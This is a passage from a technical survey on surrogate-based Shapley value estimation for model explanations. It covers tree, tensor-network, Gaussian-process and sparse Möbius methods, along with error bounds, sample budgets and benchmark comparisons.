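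ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the words, runs the language model on each masked text and fits boosted trees to the outputs. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients recursively. At a node that tests feature $i$, if the subtrees for "absent" and "present" have coefficients $a_T$ and $b_T$ on a feature set $T$, the tree rooted at that node has coefficient $(a_T+b_T)/2$ on $T$ and $(a_T-b_T)/2$ on $T\cup\{i\}$. For the tree with leaves 0, 4 and 6, the lower node gives 5 on the empty set and $-1$ on {2}. The root then gives 2.5 on the empty set, $-2.5$ on {1}, $-0.5$ on {2} and 0.5 on {1,2}. Multiplying the two single-feature coefficients by $-2$ gives the Shapley values 5 and 1 again.

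Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the fit of the full expansion on the two tasks that Butler and colleagues examined. ProxySPEX can also re-estimate the retained coefficients by regression on the original outputs, if doing so improves the cross-validated fit.

### What truncation and random masks leave out

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that dropping terms changes the Shapley values by an amount that depends on the energy of those terms, which is the mean square of their contribution to the model's output. This guarantees stability, but a small loss of energy can still reduce a feature's Shapley value to zero. In the three-feature game, two of the eight coefficients have absolute value 23/8, two have 7/8 and four have 3/8. Keeping the largest four preserves 95% of the variance and gives the Shapley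 values (5.75, 1.75, 0). Feature 3 falls from 1 to 0 because all its coefficients are among the four dropped.

ProxySPEX's random masks are a further concern when the goal is Shapley values. Each mask includes each word with probability 1/2, so for a 400-word text, nearly all masks keep between 170 and 230 words. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, including the sizes near 0 and 400 that this sample never reaches. A surrogate can therefore predict the output for typical masks very well and still give poor Shapley values. Butler and colleagues judge their surrogates mainly by how well they predict the output under new random masks, which does not test whether the Shapley values are accurate. The test is more appropriate for their main aim, which was to find important interactions.

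Trees also fail on interactions without a hierarchy. For example, a parity function on five features still averages zero after any four of them are fixed, so no split improves the fit until the fifth. An algorithm that chooses one split at a time therefore has no basis for choosing the first four. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with simulated functions made of ten random five-feature parities, on which boosted trees performed badly.

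### Interaction indices from trees

Sometimes we want to measure an interaction between features rather than a single attribution. The Shapley interaction index $I(T)$ is one such measure for a set $T$, and $k$-additive surrogates use it as a parameter. For the pair {1,2} in the three-feature game, it is $2+3/2=3.5$.

ProxySPEX can compute this index from its Fourier coefficients, but a leaf at depth $D$ expands into $2^D$ parity functions, and a full tree can have up to $4^D$ coefficients. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid the expansion. Their method, ProxySHAP, takes each leaf separately. Suppose a leaf with value $c$ requires $p$ features to be present and $r$ to be absent. Its Möbius coefficients are $c$ or $-c$ on the sets that contain all $p$ features and any selection of the $r$. The index depends only on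 the sizes of these sets, so one can group them. If $T$ lies entirely on the path to the leaf and $u$ of its members are among the $r$ absent features, the leaf contributes

$$c\sum_{i=0}^{r-u}(-1)^{i+u}\binom{r-u}{i}\frac{1}{p+u+i-|T|+1}.$$

If any member of $T$ is missing from the path, the leaf contributes nothing. The sum has at most $r+1$ terms instead of $2^r$. Changing the last fraction gives the Banzhaf index and several other indices.

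For a full tree of depth 10, each of the 1,024 leaves has 45 pairs on its path, so computing all pairwise indices takes 46,080 leaf contributions. The Fourier route uses up to 1,048,576 coefficients. Thies and colleagues measured speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. The advantage depends on limiting the order of the interactions. Computing interactions of every order still takes up to $2^D$ steps per leaf, because a path with $D$ features has that many subsets.

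### When residual correction does harm

A tree's interaction indices have the same misspecification bias as its Shapley values. The first tree gives the pair {1,2} an index of 2, and the missing 1.5 belongs to the residual. ProxySHAP can estimate the residual's indices with a version of MSR for interactions, but the estimates become much noisier as the order rises. If one draws a coalition size uniformly and then a random coalition of that size, the variance of MSR for an interaction of order $k$ is at most of the order of

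$$\frac{\|v\|_\infty^2\log d}{m}\ \text{ for }k=1,\qquad\frac{\|v\|_\infty^2\,d^{\,k-1}}{m}\ \text{ for }k\ge2,$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the game, or of the residual when MSR is used for correction. Thies and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so the growth with $d$ is real.

This happens because an interaction index can depend heavily on coalitions that the sampler rarely draws. With 100 features, the index of {1,2} gives the value of the coalition {1,2} a weight of 1/99, but the chance of drawing that coalition is only 1 in 499,950. A sample of 10,000 coalitions will probably not include it. If it appears, MSR multiplies its residual by 5,050 before averaging. For the Shapley value of feature 1, the corresponding coalition is {1}, which is drawn with a chance of 1 in 10,100 and has a multiplier of 101. For the interaction index of a triple, the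 multiplier is 166,650.

Correction therefore replaces the tree's bias with sampling noise, and whether this is worthwhile depends on which is larger. Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with and without correction on the 32 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark of tabular data:

- For single features, correction reliably improved the estimates.
- For pairs, it reduced the error substantially as the budget grew, but the benefit shrank as the number of features increased.
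- For higher orders, it could increase the error in medium-sized games, even with large budgets.

Their rule of thumb is to correct interactions only in games with fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $d^{k-1}$. In their experiments on medium-sized games, the second condition meant budgets above 10,000. One could infer a smaller budget from the formula alone, since $d^{k-1}$ is only 100 for pairs among 100 features. The size of the residual also matters, which one cannot know in advance.

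The theorem does not strictly apply to ProxySHAP, which fits and corrects with the same coalitions. Correction also makes the output dense, because MSR has to compute a value for every pair and nearly all of these values are noisy and non-zero, even for pairs that never share a path in the trees and would otherwise get zero. When Thies and colleagues explained the image-text model CLIP using 60 to 72 image patches and words, correction made the method about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

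### Tensor networks

A game with $d$ features has $2^d$ Möbius coefficients, which fit in a table with $d$ dimensions of length 2. A tensor network represents this table as a product of many small tables. The tensor trains described earlier, for example, use a chain of matrices. The size of the small tables limits how complicated the interactions can be, but not their order.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a network of this kind to a model near an input and reuse it for other nearby inputs. Their method, TN-SHAP, represents each feature by a short vector $(x_j,1)$. Replacing this with $(tx_j,1)$ makes the feature fully present at $t=1$ and absent at $t=0$. To explain feature $i$, TN-SHAP gives all other features the same $t$ and takes the difference between the network's outputs with $i$ present and absent. This difference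 is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d-1$, so its values at $d$ points determine its coefficients. Computing these values takes $2d$ passes through the network per feature.

The polynomial is Owen's integrand. For feature 1 in the three-feature game, it is $4+2t+3t^2$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is the correct Shapley value, 6. The algorithm printed in the paper instead multiplies the coefficients by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 8/3. The coefficient of $t^s$ is a total of Möbius coefficients and needs the weight $1/(s+1)$, but the algorithm treats it as a total over coalitions of size $s$. Heidari and colleagues report that their results match direct enumeration, so their software presumably uses the right weights. Gauss-Legendre quadrature would integrate the polynomial without these weights and need only half as many points.

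They also prove that if a surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the game on every coalition, each of its Shapley values is within $2\varepsilon$ of the game's, and each interaction index of order $k$ is within $2^k\varepsilon$. These bounds hold for any surrogate, but they depend on the largest error over all $2^d$ coalitions, which a sample of coalitions cannot establish.

The vectors can include more entries, such as $\sin x_j$ and $\cos x_j$, to capture nonlinear effects. An absent feature then has zero in both entries, although no value of $x_j$ makes both zero. The attributions are exact for this game, but the game's meaning is unclear, as it is with PKeX-Shapley's factor of 1.

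### Gaussian processes that choose the next coalition

All the estimators above that sample coalitions do so without regard to which features have turned out to matter. If each evaluation takes minutes, it is worth spending some computation on choosing the next one. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, do this with a Gaussian process over coalitions. Its kernel is

$$k(S,S')=\sigma^2\prod_{j\,\in\,S\triangle S'}e^{-1/\ell_j},$$

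where $S\triangle S'$ contains the features that belong to only one of the two coalitions. A lengthscale $\ell_j=10$ multiplies the covariance by 0.90 when the coalitions differ on feature $j$, and $\ell_j=1$ multiplies it by 0.37. Fitting the lengthscales therefore amounts to learning which features change the value most.

The kernel is a product game as a function of $S$. The mean of the fitted process is a weighted sum of $m$ such games, one per evaluated coalition, so elementary symmetric polynomials give its Shapley values in $O(d^2)$ time per coalition. The inputs of this surrogate are coalitions, so the question of what a factor of 1 means for an absent feature does not arise. The Shapley values are jointly Gaussian, as in GP-SHAP, and their covariance also has a closed form.

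Without observation noise, the mean of the Gaussian process equals the game's value at every evaluated coalition. Evaluating all coalitions therefore makes the surrogate equal to the game, so ShaplEIG is consistent without residual correction.

To choose the next coalition, ShaplEIG calculates how much information its value would give about the Shapley values. For Gaussian variables, this expected information gain is

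$$-\tfrac12\log\bigl(1-\rho^2(S)\bigr),$$

where $\rho^2(S)$ is the share of the remaining variance of $v(S)$ that knowledge of the Shapley values would explain. A coalition with a very uncertain value can therefore be a poor choice, if the uncertainty concerns interactions that have little effect on the attributions.

The gain depends on the observed values only through the kernel's parameters, so with fixed parameters one could plan the whole sequence of coalitions in advance. ShaplEIG adapts to the data only because it refits the lengthscales after every evaluation.

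This makes the method slow enough that the computation can take hours or days. With $t$ evaluations so far and $c$ candidate coalitions, each iteration takes on the order of $t^3+d^4+ct^2$ operations, and refitting repeats the $t^3$ step many times. For a budget of 1,000, even a single $t^3$ step per iteration adds up to about $2.5\times10^{11}$ operations.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, present a much faster version. It models only the odd part of the game, which determines the Shapley values. Replacing both coalitions by their complements leaves the kernel unchanged, so the odd and even parts of the process are independent. The odd part has the kernel

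$$k_{\text{odd}}(S,S')=\tfrac12\bigl[k(S,S')-k(S,\bar S')\bigr].$$

ShapleyOG evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and uses half the difference within each pair as one observation. Rundel and colleagues prove that, with fixed kernel parameters, this gives the same distribution of the Shapley values as the full process. Pairing halves the number of observations, so each $t^3$ step takes an eighth of the time.

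ShapleyOG saves further computation by refitting the kernel parameters only occasionally and updating the information gains in between. It also writes the prior covariance of the Shapley values as a double integral and computes it by quadrature. With a fixed number of nodes, this takes on the order of $d^2$ operations instead of $d^4$.

In the experiments, ShapleyOG matched ShaplEIG's accuracy with up to 1,634 times less overhead. Choosing coalitions adaptively can now be worthwhile when an evaluation takes a tenth of a second, not only when it takes minutes. The reported uncertainty is still reliable only if the kernel describes the game well, which a few hundred evaluations cannot fully check.

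### When each evaluation means retraining a model

For some games, even a few hundred evaluations are impractical. Suppose the players are artists whose pictures are in an image generator's training data, and $v(S)$ is the quality of the images from a model trained only on the work of the artists in $S$. Each evaluation then requires training a new model. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the retraining and the sum over coalitions with approximations.

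Lu and colleagues keep the model trained on everyone's data and, for each coalition, generate images only from prompts that name artists in the coalition. They use the score of these images as a proxy for $v(S)$. They then fit boosted trees to predict the score from the coalition and compute the trees' Shapley values with TreeSHAP. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion with Post-Impressionist paintings and to FLUX.1 with fashion products, among other tests.

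If $\tilde v$ is the game without retraining and $\hat v$ is the fitted ensemble, the total error is

$$\phi_i(\hat v)-\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v-\tilde v)+\phi_i(\tilde v-v).$$

SurrogateSHAP makes no residual correction, so the first term includes any bias from misspecified trees. Correction could remove that bias, but reducing the second term would require retraining models. Lu and colleagues bound the second term by assuming that training on fewer artists hardly changes the images for the remaining prompts. This assumption leaves out part of an artist's possible contribution. For example, if Van Gogh's paintings also improve the model's imitations of Gauguin, he gets no credit for that in the game without retraining.

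## How many evaluations a surrogate class needs

Shapley values take little compute to extract from polynomials, boosted trees, sparse Fourier expansions and Gaussian processes, but these classes differ in how many evaluations of the game they need for a good fit. A class that is too small leaves a large residual, but a larger one has more coefficients, and may have more than the evaluation budget can determine.

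### Residual, budget and computation

Let $v^*$ be the surrogate that a method would fit if it could evaluate every coalition, and $\hat v$ the one it fits to $m$ evaluations. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(\hat v)=\phi_i(v-v^*)+\phi_i(v^*-\hat v).$$

The first part of the error comes from the surrogate class and the second from sampling. For polynomials fitted with KernelSHAP's weights and constraints, the first part is zero whatever terms the polynomial includes. A small class still increases the second part, because everything it cannot fit acts as noise in the regression.

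Computation is the third constraint. Rundel and colleagues ask that a surrogate class allow efficient extraction of Shapley values, but as a polynomial grows, fitting it becomes impractical long before extracting the values does. The table shows how quickly this happens with 100 features. The last column gives the memory needed to store a square regression matrix in double precision.

| Order | Terms of this order | Terms up to this order | Smallest regression matrix |
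|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 KB |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 204 MB |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,750 | 222 GB |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,087,975 | 134 TB |

If an evaluation takes a second, the 166,750 evaluations for a full cubic take 46 hours. If it takes a millisecond, they take less than three minutes, and the bottleneck becomes solving the regression, which takes more than $10^{15}$ operations.

### What the leverage-score bound guarantees

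Having as many evaluations as terms only makes the regression solvable. For a polynomial with $d'$ terms, Fumagalli and colleagues state a guarantee that extends the one for LeverageSHAP. If one samples coalitions by the leverage scores of the larger regression, then

$$m=O\Bigl(d'\log\frac{d'}{\delta}+\frac{d'}{\varepsilon\delta}\Bigr)$$

evaluations give a fit whose weighted squared error is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and $\delta$, that is about 94,000 evaluations for the full quadratic in 100 features and 3.7 million for the full cubic.

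This bounds the error of the fit, not of any attribution, but the projection argument connects the two. Let $R$ be the smallest weighted squared error in the class,

$$R=\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(|S|)\,\bigl(v(S)-v^*(S)\bigr)^2.$$

Since $v^*$ is the orthogonal projection of $v$, Pythagoras's theorem puts the sampled fit within a squared distance of $\varepsilon R$ from $v^*$. Projecting both onto the linear functions cannot move them further apart, and for linear functions with the same total, the squared distance is $1/d$ times the squared distance between their coefficients. Hence

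$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le d\,\varepsilon R.$$

Musco and Witter give the same kind of bound for the linear case. It limits the combined error across all features, so a feature with a small attribution can still have a large relative error. The bound also depends on $R$, which is unknown in advance.

For attributions, the bound makes large polynomials look worse than they are. In large independent samples without pairing, the calculation that gave $31/m$ for the three-feature game gives

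$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\approx\frac{d(d-1)R}{m}$$

for any polynomial class, with no $d'$ in it. The Shapley values are only $d$ combinations of the coefficients, and noise in all the other combinations does them no harm. The number of terms therefore sets a threshold that the budget has to clear. Well above the threshold, only the residual matters.

Near the threshold, the error is larger than this formula predicts. A regression on Gaussian inputs with $r$ rows and $p$ coefficients has a variance $r/(r-p-1)$ times its large-sample value. The inputs here are not Gaussian, but the factor is a useful guide. It is about 1.1 with ten rows per coefficient and about 2 with two rows per coefficient, and it grows without limit as the number of coefficients approaches the number of rows.

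### Low degree, sparsity and smoothness

If the game is unrestricted, each of its $2^d$ values could be arbitrary. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that statisticians face the same problem when they design experiments. They usually assume that high-order interactions are rare, which limits the degree of the game, or that only a few factors matter, which limits the number of its terms.

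Limiting the degree to $k$ still leaves on the order of $d^k$ coefficients. Limiting the number of terms to $s$, without specifying which ones, is a much stronger restriction, because the algorithm then only has to identify $s$ sets of features and estimate their $s$ coefficients. With both limits, identifying one term takes about $k\log_2(d/k)$ bits, which is about 15 bits for a triple among 100 features.

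Sparsity also depends on the basis, since a game with few Möbius terms can have many Fourier terms and vice versa. An algorithm for sparse games can only exploit sparsity in its own basis.

A smoothness prior excludes nothing but makes some terms more expensive than others. The Gaussian process of Rundel and colleagues multiplies the covariance of two coalitions by $\rho=e^{-1/\ell}$ for every feature on which they differ. In the Fourier basis, this gives the coefficient of a set $T$ the prior variance

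$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac{1+\rho}2\Bigr)^{d-|T|}\Bigl(\frac{1-\rho}2\Bigr)^{|T|}.$$

With lengthscale $\ell=10$, each additional feature in a term divides the term's variance by about 20. But there are so many more sets of higher order that, with 100 features, most of the prior variance lies around order 5. With $\ell=100$, orders 1 and 2 hold 96% of the non-constant variance. How strongly the prior favours simple games therefore depends on the fitted lengthscales. A fit with this prior always gives a definite answer, even when $m$ is far below the number of possible terms, so there is no threshold below which the user can tell that the budget is too small.

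### Finding sparse Möbius terms

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that exactly recovers a sparse, low-degree game with $O(sk\log(d/k))$ evaluations. The algorithm uses group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

The value of the full coalition is the sum of all Möbius coefficients. If we remove a group of features, the new value is the sum over terms that involve none of them, and the drop is the sum over terms that involve at least one. A single evaluation thus splits the terms into two groups and gives the total of each. The algorithm keeps splitting any group whose total is not zero until only one possible term remains.

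The three-feature game with coefficients 4 on {1}, 2 on {1,2} and 3 on {1,2,3} becomes a 100-feature game if we add 97 features that have no effect. The full coalition has value 9. If the first group removed happens to be those 97, the value stays at 9, and this one evaluation rules out every term that involves any of them. Removing feature 3 as well gives 6, so the terms with feature 3 total 3 and the others total 6. Removing feature 2 too gives 4, which separates the term on {1} from the term on {1,2}. Four more evaluations settle the rest. In general we do not know in advance which groups to remove, but binary search finds each member of a term in about $\log_2(d/k)$ steps.

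Later evaluations mix terms from several groups, because $v(S)$ includes every term inside $S$. So the algorithm handles the groups in an order that lets it subtract the terms it has already found.

Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can use far fewer evaluations. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to $s$, specifying the game takes at least $sk\log_2(d/k)$ bits. Each evaluation returns a whole number no larger than $s^2$, which gives at most about $2\log_2s+1$ bits. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per evaluation gives a lower bound within a factor of order $\log s$ of the algorithm's count.

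The algorithm chooses each coalition based on the results of earlier evaluations, so it can't take full advantage of a GPU that could evaluate hundreds of coalitions at once. A second version needs $O(sk^2\log d)$ evaluations but makes them in $O(k^2\log d)$ batches, and the number of batches doesn't depend on the number of terms.

Random coalitions would be simpler, but they make nested terms hard to separate. Distinguishing a term on ten features from a term on nine of them requires a coalition that contains the nine and lacks the tenth. If each feature is included with probability 1/2, such a coalition appears once in 1,024 draws. Raising the probability to 0.9 makes it appear once in 26, but the two terms' indicators then agree so often that their normalised overlap rises from 0.71 to 0.95, and a regression can hardly separate them. Drawing the coalition size uniformly, as LeverageSHAP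 does, produces such a coalition about once in 110 draws, also with an overlap of 0.95.

Two assumptions make the algorithm hard to use for explanations. The first is that coefficients never cancel within a group. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a credit score and another subtracts 1. The full coalition has value 0, so the algorithm stops after one evaluation without finding either feature, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1. Exact cancellation is unlikely with real-valued coefficients, but near-cancellation is common and can cause the same error when the algorithm uses a threshold instead of testing for exactly zero.

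The second assumption is that the values are exact, and the paper leaves noise as an open question. A trained network's game probably has thousands of small coefficients besides the large ones, and the algorithm must either treat them as noise or find them too. The experiments used hypergraphs from digital circuits and metabolic networks, which really are sparse. In their work on language models, Kang and colleagues abandoned an earlier sparse Möbius algorithm because of noise, so the near-optimal count is better evidence of how many evaluations sparsity could save than of how many it saves today.

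### Guarantees for the largest error

The bounds so far concern exact recovery or average error. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies how many evaluations it takes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the game on every coalition. It assumes values between −1 and 1 and covers both exact evaluations and those with noise of standard deviation about $\sigma$. The table below omits constants, and its last column uses $d=100$, $k=3$, $s=50$ and $\sigma=\varepsilon$.

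| Assumption | Evaluations | Order of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree at most $k$ | exact | $d^k$ | 170,000 |
| Degree at most $k$ | noisy | $d^{k+1}\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 17 million |
| $s$ Fourier terms of any order | exact | $sd$, up to logarithms | 5,000 |
| $s\le d$ Fourier terms of any order | noisy | $s^2d\,\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 250,000 |
| $s$ Möbius terms of degree at most $k$, no cancellation | exact | $sk\log(d/k)$ | 760 |

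The lower bounds hold even for algorithms that choose each coalition adaptively. With noise, low-degree games need a factor of $d$ more evaluations because the surrogate must be accurate on all $2^d$ coalitions at once, and on some of them the errors in the coefficients will combine in the worst way. Many explanation games have no noise, since a fixed model with fixed background points always returns the same value. Drawing new background points for each evaluation, or sampling a language model's output, adds noise.

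A small average error is far easier to achieve. Van Doornmalen and colleagues cite a result of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili that, for a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of random evaluations needed grows only with $\log d$. The squared Fourier coefficients of a bounded function sum to at most 1, so only a few can be large. The method estimates those and drops the rest.

This may not be enough for maximising the game through a surrogate, because the search tends to pick coalitions where the surrogate overestimates the game. The paper's example is the game $f(x)=\frac1d\sum_ix_i$, with $x_i=1$ for present features and $-1$ for absent ones, and the surrogate $f(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_ix_i$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the surrogate is exactly $-f$. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.2, while the game's values range from −1 to 1, yet its maximum is at the empty coalition,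 where the game has its minimum.

The surrogate also gets every Shapley value wrong, giving −0.02 instead of 0.02. The game's root-mean-square value is 0.1, so an error of 0.2 is worse than predicting zero everywhere. This makes the failure easier to detect than it looks, since computing the share of variance explained would reveal it. Evaluating the full coalition would too.

### Which average matters for Shapley values

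Shapley values are averages over coalitions, so they do not need a surrogate that is accurate everywhere. The projection argument gives a guarantee for any surrogate, trees included, that matches the game on the empty and full coalitions. If $\bar q^2$ is its mean squared residual over coalitions drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities, then

$$\|\phi(v)-\phi(\hat v)\|^2\le2\,\Bigl(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}\Bigr)\,\bar q^2.$$

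With 100 features, the factor is 10.4, so each attribution is off by at most $3.2\,\bar q$, and the root-mean-square error over the features is at most $0.32\,\bar q$.

The choice of average matters here. Most of the theory above, including the logarithmic result, uses an average over coalitions that include each feature independently with probability 1/2. Suppose a surrogate for 100 features has an error of $c$ in the Fourier coefficients of all 4,851 triples that contain feature 1, and $-c$ in those of 4,851 other triples. It matches the game on the empty and full coalitions, and its root-mean-square error under this average is about $98c$. But its attribution to feature 1 is off by $2\times4{,}851\,c/3=3{,}234c$, about 33 times the root-mean-square error. The surrogate's error is small on coalitions of about 50 features, which dominate the average, and large on very small and very large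 ones.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which trains an approximate value function and then samples $M$ random orders of it, adds the sampling error to the bound of $2\varepsilon$ that follows from a uniform error of $\varepsilon$:

$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}}+2\varepsilon,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the marginal contributions. More random orders shrink only the first term. The uniform bound is necessary for tasks such as searching for the smallest set of words that preserves a prediction. For attributions alone, paying for it is usually a waste of evaluations.

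### Errors in the evaluations themselves

Estimating each $v(S)$ involves the same trade-off between too little data and too simple a model. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) study it for the observational game in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*. They consider the model $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_2$ with independent features and 100 data points, only one of which, (5, 1), has $x_1=5$. Averaging over the data points that match $x_1=5$ gives $v(\{1\})=10$ instead of 0, so feature 1 receives half the credit for a prediction it does not affect. Assuming independence would fix this error but cause a different one when features are correlated, and evaluating more coalitions would correct neither.

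High-order interactions need more samples. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* varies the number of samples used to estimate each value between 100 and a million. With too few samples for an interaction's order, spurious lower-order effects appear. An interaction among seven features was detectable with a reasonable number of samples but could not be estimated precisely, which is expected because the noise in Möbius coefficients grows exponentially with their order.

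### How many terms 10,000 evaluations support

Theory leaves out the constants, so experiments are needed to show how many terms a given budget can support in real games. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with OddSHAP, which fits only selected odd-order terms. They fixed the budget at 10,000 evaluations, varied the number of terms from about 200 to 5,000, and compared each version with LeverageSHAP, the same regression without interactions.

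Accuracy improved sharply at first. With about 1,000 terms, or ten evaluations per term, the mean squared error was at least 6 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on every game in the comparison, and 62 times smaller on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. The main plot omits a real-estate dataset because the improvements on it were so large. If the error is proportional to the remaining odd residual, as it is in large samples, these 1,000 terms removed at least five sixths of the odd residual left by the linear surrogate.

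The gains reversed when the surrogate had too many terms. At two evaluations per term, a budget of 10,000 evaluations allows 5,000 terms, but paired sampling turns those evaluations into only 5,000 half-differences. The regression then has one row per coefficient, so it can fit every observation perfectly, including the noise. Ten evaluations per term works because the regression has five rows per coefficient, with a Gaussian factor of about 1.25. The pattern was the same with 5,000 and 20,000 evaluations, and the benefit of interactions grew with the budget.

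These budgets are large for the smallest games. A game with 14 features has only 16,384 coalitions, so 10,000 evaluations cover 61% of them. The results for games with 60 or more features are more informative about sparsity, because 1,000 terms are a tiny fraction of the possible terms in those games.

Which terms a surrogate includes matters as much as how many. In Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP experiments, adding about 600 triples chosen without looking at the data brought only modest improvements in games with 60 features. OddSHAP uses 1,000 terms, which is not many more, but it selects them with boosted trees. The two papers use different models, so this comparison is only rough.

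### A fixed design and its failure on deep networks

If the degree is low and known, the search for terms is unnecessary. *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (Zhou, Mee, Hamers and Zheng, 2025) instead uses a fixed design that treats each feature as an experimental factor with two levels, present and absent. Under certain conditions, mainly that there are no interactions of order 5 or above, this design gives the exact Shapley values for $d$ features from fewer than $4d^2-4$ coalitions. For 100 features, that is fewer than 39,996.

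Hu and Wang's formula for games of order 4 needs only 10,102 evaluations. That is far fewer than the 161,800 odd-order coefficients of such a game, because the formula uses only certain sums of them.

A small design causes aliasing, which means that different terms become indistinguishable on the chosen coalitions. Suppose we evaluate only the coalitions of even size in the three-feature game: $\emptyset$, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, with values 0, 6, 4 and 0. On these four, the parity function of feature 1 equals that of the pair {2,3}. Averaging $v(S)\,\chi_{\{1\}}(S)$ gives $-2.5$, which is the sum of their coefficients, $-23/8$ and $3/8$, and the four values are not enough to determine each coefficient separately. The designs of Zhou and colleagues avoid harmful aliasing among the orders they allow, but terms of order 5 and above can still distort the result.

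Fumagalli and colleagues compared this method, which they call FFD-RD, with surrogates fitted to random coalitions. The table gives mean squared errors. The other two methods used about 100 evaluations per feature.

| Game (features) | Model | FFD-RD | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate (15) | boosted trees | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ |
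| Breast cancer (30) | boosted trees | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Film reviews (14) | DistilBERT | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Images (16) | vision transformer | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |

On the tree models, the fixed design was 50 to 190 times as accurate as the linear surrogate. It did about as well as OddSHAP or better, since it needs fewer than 896 coalitions for the real-estate data and OddSHAP had 1,722. On the two deep networks, it was 15 to 21 times less accurate than the linear surrogate, and the smaller budget can account for only about a factor of two of that difference.

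LeverageSHAP also omits terms of order 5, but it did not fail like this because it samples coalitions at random, so the omitted terms behave like noise and partly average out. A fixed design aliases these terms with particular lower-order terms, which produces the same error every time.

The inventors' bias correction, which takes another $O(d^2)$ evaluations, reduced the error on the image model to $6.8\times10^{-5}$ but slightly increased it on the language model. Both results are weak evidence, because in each one the mean and quartiles are identical, which suggests that each comes from a single prediction.

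To find out why the models differ, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the Fourier coefficients of each game from 100,000 evaluations and summed their squares by order. The tree models had almost none of this total beyond order 5, while both deep networks had a substantial share there. This fits the accuracy results, but two networks are a small sample. The tree games also average over 50 background points, while the network games use a single baseline, and averaging could itself weaken high-order interactions. Comparing trees and networks on the same data with the same value function would separate the effect of the model type from the effect of averaging.

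### Testing a surrogate on held-out coalitions

A user who does not know whether a game is sparse or of low degree can hold out some evaluations and test the surrogate on them. The residuals on the training coalitions can't replace this test, because overfitting makes them smaller than the errors on other coalitions.

Even-order errors do not affect Shapley values, so the test should use complementary pairs and compare each pair's half-difference, $\frac12[v(S)-v(\bar S)]$, with the surrogate's prediction. If the pairs are drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities, the guarantee above applies to the odd residual alone. With 100 features and a root-mean-square residual of 0.05 on the held-out half-differences, the typical attribution error is at most about 0.016. Two hundred pairs use less than 4% of the budget in the 101-feature benchmark and estimate the mean square to within roughly 10% if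 the residuals are close to normal.

The sizes of the held-out coalitions matter as much as their number. Suppose the model's output changes only when 20 particular features out of 100 are all present. If each feature is included with probability 1/2, a coalition contains all 20 about once in a million draws, so the test would almost certainly miss the interaction. If the coalition's size is instead drawn uniformly from 1 to 99, about one coalition in 26 contains them.

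A small residual is good evidence that the attributions are right, but they can also be accurate when the residual is large. For example, if the surrogate misses a parity function on nine features with coefficient 0.1, the residual has magnitude 0.1 on every coalition, while each of the nine attributions is off by only 0.022. A more direct test is to estimate the Shapley values of the residual from the held-out coalitions, as RegressionMSR does. If these estimates differ from zero by clearly more than their standard errors, the class is too small or the fit is poor.

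*Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) uses a neural network in place of the value function to divide responsibility for carbon emissions. Errors of opposite sign cancel when attributions are averaged over many time periods, so the paper's error bound for these averages depends on the network's mean bias, which the user can estimate. An explanation of a single prediction has no time periods to average over, so errors can cancel only across coalitions.

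Adding evaluations until the attributions stop changing is reasonable for polynomial surrogates, because their attributions converge to the right values. With tree surrogates that lack residual correction, or a fixed design with aliased terms, the attributions can stabilize just as steadily at wrong values, and only checking the surrogate on coalitions left out of the fit will reveal the error.

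## Measured accuracy and running time

Four recent papers compare most of these estimators, usually on games whose exact values could be computed. In all three that measure single-feature attributions, linear surrogates with paired sampling beat permutation sampling, and adding well-chosen interactions usually improves on linear surrogates once the budget is large enough. Their results for boosted trees conflict.

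### About 100 evaluations per feature

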